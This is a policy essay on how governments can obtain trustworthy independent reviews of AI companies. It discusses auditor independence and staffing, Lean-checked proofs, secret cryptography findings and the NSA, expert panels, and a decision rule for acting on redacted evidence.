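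The usual objection to general auditors is that they don't understand the technology. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because it can't audit a role it doesn't understand. An accountant could confirm that OpenAI's staff ran every required test and signed the forms, but might not notice that the tests were too easy.

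Desai accepts that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. The two skills also overlap more than the argument suggests. METR's researchers caught the miscounted answer in Anthropic's staff survey, the kind of error auditors look for. Eric Syphard, head of AI at Booz Allen, a contractor that evaluates AI systems for clients, told Curi that many current technical tests leave out how often a model creates software vulnerabilities and how much its responses vary.

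Teams that combine auditors and technical experts seem the obvious answer. Illinois will let an auditor contract with experts in model safety, so an accounting firm could examine a company's records and controls while Apollo or METR tested its models. Someone would have to make sure that the firm signing the report understood what its subcontractors had found.

### Are there enough reviewers?

METR's website names 25 technical staff. METR and Apollo have each put six people inside one company. Putting six people in each of the six companies in the White House accord would take 36 people. Three such teams per company, in keeping with the AI Evaluator Forum's call for several organisations, would take 108. A single large accounting firm employs far more people than that, but few people have the right skills, and AI companies want to hire them too.

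Higher pay can solve part of the staffing problem. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, Barnes explained that METR has to compete with AI companies for staff because the companies' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained their models. METR's *Careers* page now advertises base salaries competitive with the top companies. Apollo and others are also hiring. But new recruits need time to learn the work, and the accord's deadline for appointing auditors is only weeks away.

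A shortage of reviewers makes them more dependent on one another's good opinion and gives a regulator fewer to choose from. The *Position Statement* from interface, a European think tank, urges the EU and its member states to increase the supply of reviewers through grants and competitions, and to consider expanding their own testing bodies. Government testers would also have the advantage of not needing a company's business.

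### Ways to make reviewers less dependent

| Remedy | What it would improve | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Central funding | A reviewer would not lose income by displeasing the company | The company could still restrict access |
| Assignment by a regulator | The company could not shop for a lenient reviewer | There are few reviewers, and officials may have favourites |
| Accreditation | Unqualified reviewers would find it harder to get work | AI has no settled standard to test them against |
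| Rotation | Reviewers would have less time to grow attached to a company | Each new team would have to learn the company's systems |
| Several reviewers at once | Readers could see where experts disagree | It uses up scarce staff, who may share donors and opinions |
| Public conflict statements | Readers could allow for a reviewer's interests | The conflicts would remain |
| Random re-checks | Careless or false findings would be riskier for the reviewer | They work only where a question has a definite answer |

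Central funding is affordable. Even at $3 million each, yearly audits of the accord's six companies would cost $18 million, about a quarter of what METR raised in six months. A government could collect the money from the companies through a levy, as New York will do to fund its new AI office. The fee for each audit should be high enough to pay for the work, because Gujarat's auditors had been undercutting each other by skipping work.

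Assigning reviewers is politically harder. If the White House chose them, officials who distrust effective altruists could keep METR away from every company, and a later government could exclude a different group. Random selection avoids favouritism but needs a larger pool of qualified teams. Until there are enough, a regulator could publish a list of qualified teams and choose from it, explaining each choice. The company could object if a team had ties to a competitor, but the regulator would decide.

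Rotation would help keep reviewers who work in a company's office from growing too close to its staff. Chiodo described auditors who get a badge and a desk, go to Friday drinks, and then find it difficult to criticise people who have become almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called embedding "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Replacing a whole organisation every year would lose most of what it had learned, so it would be better to keep the organisation and rotate the individuals. The idea has met resistance even in finance. Three former heads of the SEC spoke to Congress in favour of compulsory auditor rotation, as Duflo and colleagues note, but it did not become law.

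Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese AI companies review each other's models. Rivals would have the skills and a strong incentive to find faults, but Curi reports that some people think competition between the companies makes such reviews unlikely. A competitor might also exaggerate or copy what it found.

These remedies could produce honest reviewers who still answer the wrong question. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that outside assessment may neglect the harms that affect people most, and cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A regulator that chooses the auditor in place of an AI company should therefore also decide what the auditor examines. Otherwise, the company can get an easy review even from a strict auditor by limiting what the review covers.

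## How can a public body use a finding when the evidence cannot be published?

A regulator can choose an independent reviewer and ask the right question, yet still be unable to publish the evidence behind the answer. Some company findings avoid this problem because anyone can check them. Mathematical proofs are the clearest example, and AI companies have produced many this year.

### What a computer can check

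OpenAI and Anthropic have written many of their proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean file contains a theorem and its proof, and a program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Anyone with the file can run the program again, so a reader doesn't need to know how the company found the proof or whether its staff are honest.

The reader does have to trust the program, which had a bug this year that could have let a false proof through. Somebody also has to read the theorem, because the program cannot check whether it is the one the company announced. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a simple example. Fermat's Last Theorem states that, for positive whole numbers, *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* never equals *c*^*n* when *n* is greater than 2. Someone could easily write it in Lean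 using "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero, and that version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept it as a statement, though nobody could prove it.

An official is more likely to be misled by a true theorem that is weaker than the one in the headline. In October OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of those (13%) did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a minister who heard that the results came "with Lean code" could easily have assumed so.

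Large proofs are also hard to check in practice. When Anthropic asked the blog's author to look at its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the 13 million lines of code were too much for the author's own computer, so Anthropic had to lend a machine with 500 gigabytes of memory.

### The committee on OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof

OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory shows what people can add to a computer's check. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. OpenAI proved that a pure version of it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, which is half of a famous prize problem. The company took the proof, unsolicited, to a panel of five outside experts chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross.

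In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, a series of public statements, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explained that a computer could settle whether the proof was valid, but that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". On 3 November Douglas and colleagues said they were comparing the definitions in the Lean code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. They found that the theorem OpenAI had offered as a test of its claim was slightly too weak to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory, so they wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed.

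The committee also said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work its construction builds on. This doesn't affect whether the theorem is true, and a proof checker wouldn't detect it, but it matters to a public body that wants to know what AI can do. If human mathematicians had already supplied most of the construction, the proof is weaker evidence that a model could produce such a result from scratch.

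The committee kept the material private while it worked, which annoyed many mathematicians. On 5 November, Lausson (2026) reported in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that the committee hoped to release the Lean version the following week, but that the 1,147 pages of written proof would have to wait. On 25 November the committee released everything it still held, marking each item as unassessed. It still thought a short, fixed delay was useful, because reviewers could then publish the proof with an account of what the proof established. But it said the group applying such a delay should not also set the policy.

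That is a good rule for any reviewer of private evidence, because a delay with no end date is hard to distinguish from suppression, even when the reviewers mean well.

### The published lattice results

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of methods for protecting data that should withstand attack by future quantum computers. One described a new attack, and the others supported the security of some lattice systems. The subject is sensitive because NIST, the US standards agency, has based several of its new post-quantum standards on lattices.

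Anthropic had shown the results two weeks earlier to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a group of 21 cryptographers who serve in a personal capacity. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) came out on the same day as the papers. It said that the new attack would need vastly more computation against NIST's current standards than the best known attacks, which were already far beyond practical reach. The group expected the attack to improve, but recommended that organisations continue moving to those standards.

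Reporters and officials therefore received an expert opinion along with the news, and other cryptographers could check that opinion against the papers. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed the results Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

Anthropic also reported finding no better attacks of several other kinds, which is harder to check. CIRG counted this in favour of some lattice systems, but a failed search is good evidence only if the searchers tried hard, and a proof checker cannot measure effort. CIRG therefore asked AI companies to share what they tried, which systems resisted, and how much effort they spent on each. A regulator should ask for the same details whenever a company reports that it looked for a danger and found none.

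### The discoveries that remain secret

Anthropic and OpenAI have also made unpublished discoveries about cryptography. On 2 December, three US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed findings affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies say the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

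The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries. There are obvious reasons to keep the methods secret, but without the dates, outsiders cannot check whether the companies reported the weaknesses "promptly", as they say they did. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the companies and the Trump administration had been discussing the subject privately since the summer.

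Both companies are moving their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, years earlier than they had planned. This is some evidence that the danger is real, since companies seldom rush expensive work because of a danger they don't believe in. But it doesn't show how soon an attack might become practical, and the government's reassurance on that point rests on evidence the public cannot see.

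*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) points out that NIST's statement names no affected systems and appears to cover only the results Anthropic published. A legislator who cited NIST's confidence in response to the secret findings would be relying on an assessment of different research.

The government may also have tried to stop the work. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) describes a New York Times report that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated with the agency. VandeHei also reported a request to pause, and said it was unclear whether every company had agreed. Soghoian cites a Reuters report that the NSA had already shut the research down and had proposed security clearances and a "first look"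 at findings from any research that continued.

In their joint statement, the companies announced no pause and endorsed the view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said it wasn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). These accounts are hard to reconcile, and the reports rely on people the public cannot question.

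VandeHei also wrote that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, that the administration has rejected or pulled back several, and that the arrangement is "like a secret regulatory regime". VandeHei thought this looked like smart, proactive governance. It may be, but Congress cannot judge because it hasn't seen the decisions.

How much the secrecy matters depends on the decision. A hospital deciding whether to replace its old encryption doesn't need to know how the weaknesses work, because NIST already recommends the change. It does need to know roughly how urgent the change is, since Soghoian warns that rushing costs more and can take important systems out of service. Congress would need much more evidence to decide whether the NSA should control cryptography research. The NSA would be a poor choice as the only adviser on that question, because it breaks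 codes as well as protecting them.

Soghoian wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them talk publicly, with NIST speaking for the government. The experts who have already seen the findings are reportedly sworn to secrecy and could lose access if they spoke. The government could still let them publicly answer a few agreed questions, such as whether "no immediate threat" is a fair summary.

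### How convenors handle evidence from companies

Bodies that advise governments on science have rules for deciding whom to believe. Most of these rules assume that readers can look up the evidence.

The International AI Safety Report began after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. More than 100 experts contribute to it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate an advisory panel. The writers have full discretion over the content. Companies and civil society groups can comment on drafts but cannot veto a passage.

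Much AI research appears without peer review, so the report also accepts other high-quality sources. It judges quality by criteria such as a clear account of methods and their limitations, an accurate treatment of earlier work, and a fair discussion of objections. A company paper can meet this standard, but a heavily redacted assessment would be unlikely to, because readers cannot examine its methods. The report could still cite the assessment's conclusion and explain the limits.

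The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The panel summarises existing research every year but does not recommend policies. Unlike the EU's scientific panel, it cannot request a company's records through a regulator. The United States, where most of the leading companies are based, voted against appointing its members.

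The US National Academies have the most useful rules for secret evidence. Federal agencies may use advice from an Academies committee only if the committee met conditions set by law. The Academies must publish the names of proposed members and invite comments. They may not appoint anyone with a relevant conflict of interest unless the conflict is unavoidable and they disclose it promptly. Meetings to gather evidence are normally open, but the committee can close them to protect material such as trade secrets or classified information. It deliberates in private, then publishes a summary of who attended, what they discussed and what materials they received. If the final report contains protected material, the Academies must publish a shorter version without it.

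Congress used this system after the attacks of September 2001, when it wanted to know whether terrorists could cause a disaster at the pools where nuclear plants store used fuel. An Academies committee with security clearances completed a classified report in 2004. The public version did not appear until April 2005, after a dispute with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission over what it could contain. It still gave the main conclusion, that an attack could, under some conditions, start a fire and release a large amount of radioactive material. Congress got an independent answer, but the regulator whose judgement was in question could argue over what the public was allowed to read. An AI company with redaction rights is in the same position.

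### Access and evidence

In September, soon after several AI companies promised to admit outside evaluators, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asked how to ensure the results would be useful. People at a hearing can easily confuse access with evidence. A company can truthfully say that six evaluators have laptops and desks in its offices without showing which records they read, what they tested, or whether their findings support the company's claims.

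Evaluators with good access can still produce weak evidence, for instance if they spend months on a question that nobody needed answered. Two researchers with no access found strong evidence when they discovered AI agents' messages on a German website. A public body should therefore ask what observation supports each claim, and treat access as one reason to think the reviewer could have made that observation.

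In a 2025 article in *Science*, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed ways to base AI policy on better evidence. They argued that policymakers first have to decide what counts as credible evidence, since standards differ between fields. They also argued that governments could help produce evidence by encouraging companies to test models before release, requiring them to disclose more about their safety practices, protecting outside researchers who act in good faith, and monitoring harms once products are in use.

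These proposals would give a legislature more information to use in a few years. They would also reduce the amount of evidence kept secret, since companies now withhold a good deal that they could safely publish. They are less useful to a committee that must vote this spring on a finding whose details could help a company's rivals.

### A committee decides on a research-speed rule

Suppose a legislative committee is considering a rule that would apply once AI had doubled the speed of a company's research. The company says its research hasn't sped up that much. An outside reviewer estimates a speedup of about 2 times, would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3, and has had to redact most of its reasoning. The committee could appoint reviewers with clearance to see everything. The committee and its rule are invented, but the company's claim and the reviewer's estimate are close to what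 Anthropic and METR published in 2026.

| Evidence | What it supports | What the committee still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| The company's statement | On the date it wrote, the company did not accept that it had reached 2 | How close it was, what it compared its speed with, and what it left out |
| The redacted outside verdict | AI has probably sped up research, and a doubling is about as likely as not | Whether the hidden reasoning supports the estimate |
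| A report from cleared reviewers | Whether the reasoning holds up, and whether the redactions hid anything that changes the answer | The exact speed, if the company's own data are ambiguous |

The committee cannot tell from the outside verdict whether the company has passed 2, because 2 is the middle of the estimate, which runs from 1.3 to 3. The two ends are about equally far from 2 in proportion (2 is 1.54 times 1.3, and 3 is 1.5 times 2), so the committee has no reason to lean either way and should put the chance of a doubling at roughly 50%.

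Whether a 50% chance is enough to apply the rule depends on how much harm each possible mistake would cause. Let *p* be the chance that the company has passed the threshold, *F* the harm from applying the rule when it hasn't, and *M* the harm from failing to apply it when it has. Applying the rule does less expected harm than not applying it if (1 − *p*) × *F* is smaller than *p* × *M*, which is true when *p* is greater than *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*).

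Suppose the rule would only require the company to admit outside reviewers. Admitting them needlessly would waste some money and staff time, so the committee might judge that harm to be a ninth of the harm from wrongly leaving them out. It should then act if *p* is above 10%, and the redacted verdict is easily good enough for that. Now suppose the rule would forbid the company to use its newest model in research for 90 days. If the committee thought a needless pause was twice as harmful as failing to impose a necessary one, it would need *p* to be above 67%, and the same verdict would not be enough.

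Cleared reviewers would be worth using to decide on the pause, but not to decide on the duty to admit reviewers. The committee could order the pause if they moved the estimate of *p* to 80%, or drop the idea if they moved it to 20%. Neither result would change the case for admitting reviewers, so the committee could impose that duty at once. The cleared reviewers might also arrive at 50%, since the hidden evidence may be ambiguous, as much of it was at Anthropic. The committee would then know that more access would probably not settle the question soon.

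Legislators could also choose a threshold that is easier to test with the evidence. If there is an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 1.3 and 3, and the uncertainty is spread evenly in proportional terms, the chance that it exceeds 1.5 is also about 80%. A threshold of 1.5 would suit an early, inexpensive measure such as admitting reviewers. The committee would have to choose the threshold before seeing the estimate. Otherwise, the company could fairly complain that the committee had picked the number to get the answer it wanted.

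### A procedure for evidence that stays private

The committee could handle the whole question in six steps:

1. Fix the question and the threshold first. "Has AI doubled research speed?" is too vague, because the answer depends on the baseline, as it did for Anthropic. The committee should choose one baseline, the date the question applies to, and how sure it must be before it acts.
2. Record the access behind each claim. Beside the company's statement, the committee would write that it had seen no underlying data. Beside the outside verdict, it would list the records and staff the reviewer had access to and the checks the reviewer made.
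3. Publish confidence and dissent. The reviewers should give a probability that the company has passed the threshold, and anyone on the team who disagrees should give their own. "Four of us say 70% and one says 40%" reveals no trade secrets.
4. List what the company withheld. Each entry should describe the kind of material, the reason for secrecy and whether it could change the conclusion. If even the description would reveal too much, a cleared official should confirm that the reason is genuine.
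5. Take the company's reply. The company should have a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, to correct errors and explain any disagreement. The committee should publish the reply next to the finding, and the reviewers should decide whether to change anything.
6. Set a date for review. A finding about research speed could be out of date in months, so the committee might let it lapse after six unless reviewers renew it. It should also reconsider the redactions then, since a secret that would have helped rivals in January may be common knowledge by July.

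The order matters most for the first step, because once the result is known, the company can argue for the definition that suits it, and a legislator who wants the rule can do the same. The other steps can overlap. A committee short of time could skip the cleared reviewers and still publish a useful record from the company's statement and the redacted verdict.

The procedure works only if somebody has the power to obtain the evidence. A committee can issue a subpoena or require access in the rule, while an academy or summit secretariat usually has to ask. If the company refuses, the convenor should publish the refusal and the claim that the missing evidence would have tested.

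### Is secret evidence undemocratic?

People who live under a rule should be able to argue with the reasons for it, and they cannot argue with evidence they haven't seen. Officials may also use secrecy to make a weak case look strong. In October 2002, shortly before Congress voted to authorise war in Iraq, US intelligence agencies gave it a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons and published a shorter version that left out many of the doubts. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2004 that the omissions had misrepresented the agencies' judgements to the public, and that most of the main judgements went further than the intelligence justified.

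Publishing confidence and dissent would have exposed the missing doubts but would not have corrected a mistake shared by everyone with clearance, so the committee also needs someone whose job is to disagree. In some British national security cases, the court hears evidence that one side may not see, and a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate argues for that side. Here the public would be the excluded side, and the committee could appoint a cleared expert to argue against the reviewers' conclusion, whichever way it went, and to publish as much of the argument as possible. Special advocates have long complained that they can hardly consult the people they represent after seeing the secret material, and this expert would have the same difficulty consulting other scientists.

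These safeguards make secret evidence acceptable for some purposes, such as temporarily requiring a company to admit reviewers, but not for a permanent ban or a criminal penalty. The company being reviewed could at least contest the evidence, because it holds the records. But any rivals covered by the same rule would be restricted based on data they could not see.

Refusing to use secret evidence also harms democracy, because elected representatives would have to make decisions without knowing how fast the company's research was moving, while the company would still know and act on that knowledge.

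### Does waiting for proof favour delay?

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warned in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that too high a standard of evidence can lead governments to neglect real risks. Tobacco companies spent decades calling for more research into whether smoking caused cancer. AI companies have a further advantage because they hold much of the evidence a cautious legislator would wait for.

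Waiting is especially risky when the finding is about how fast a company is progressing. If the company has doubled its pace, it will make as much progress during a six-month inquiry as it used to make in a year. The International AI Safety Report calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma" because early action may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but waiting for strong evidence may leave people unprotected.

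The committee can avoid demanding proof for measures that don't need it, as with the 10% standard for admitting reviewers. It could also penalize delay by whoever controls the evidence. For example, if the company does not give cleared reviewers the records they need within 60 days, the committee could assume that the company's research speed has doubled. A company below that threshold could avoid the assumption by opening its records to the reviewers, who must keep its secrets. The assumption should apply only if the company refuses the cleared reviewers. If it also applied when a company refused to publish, the company might have to choose between an undeserved penalty and showing its rivals how to go faster.
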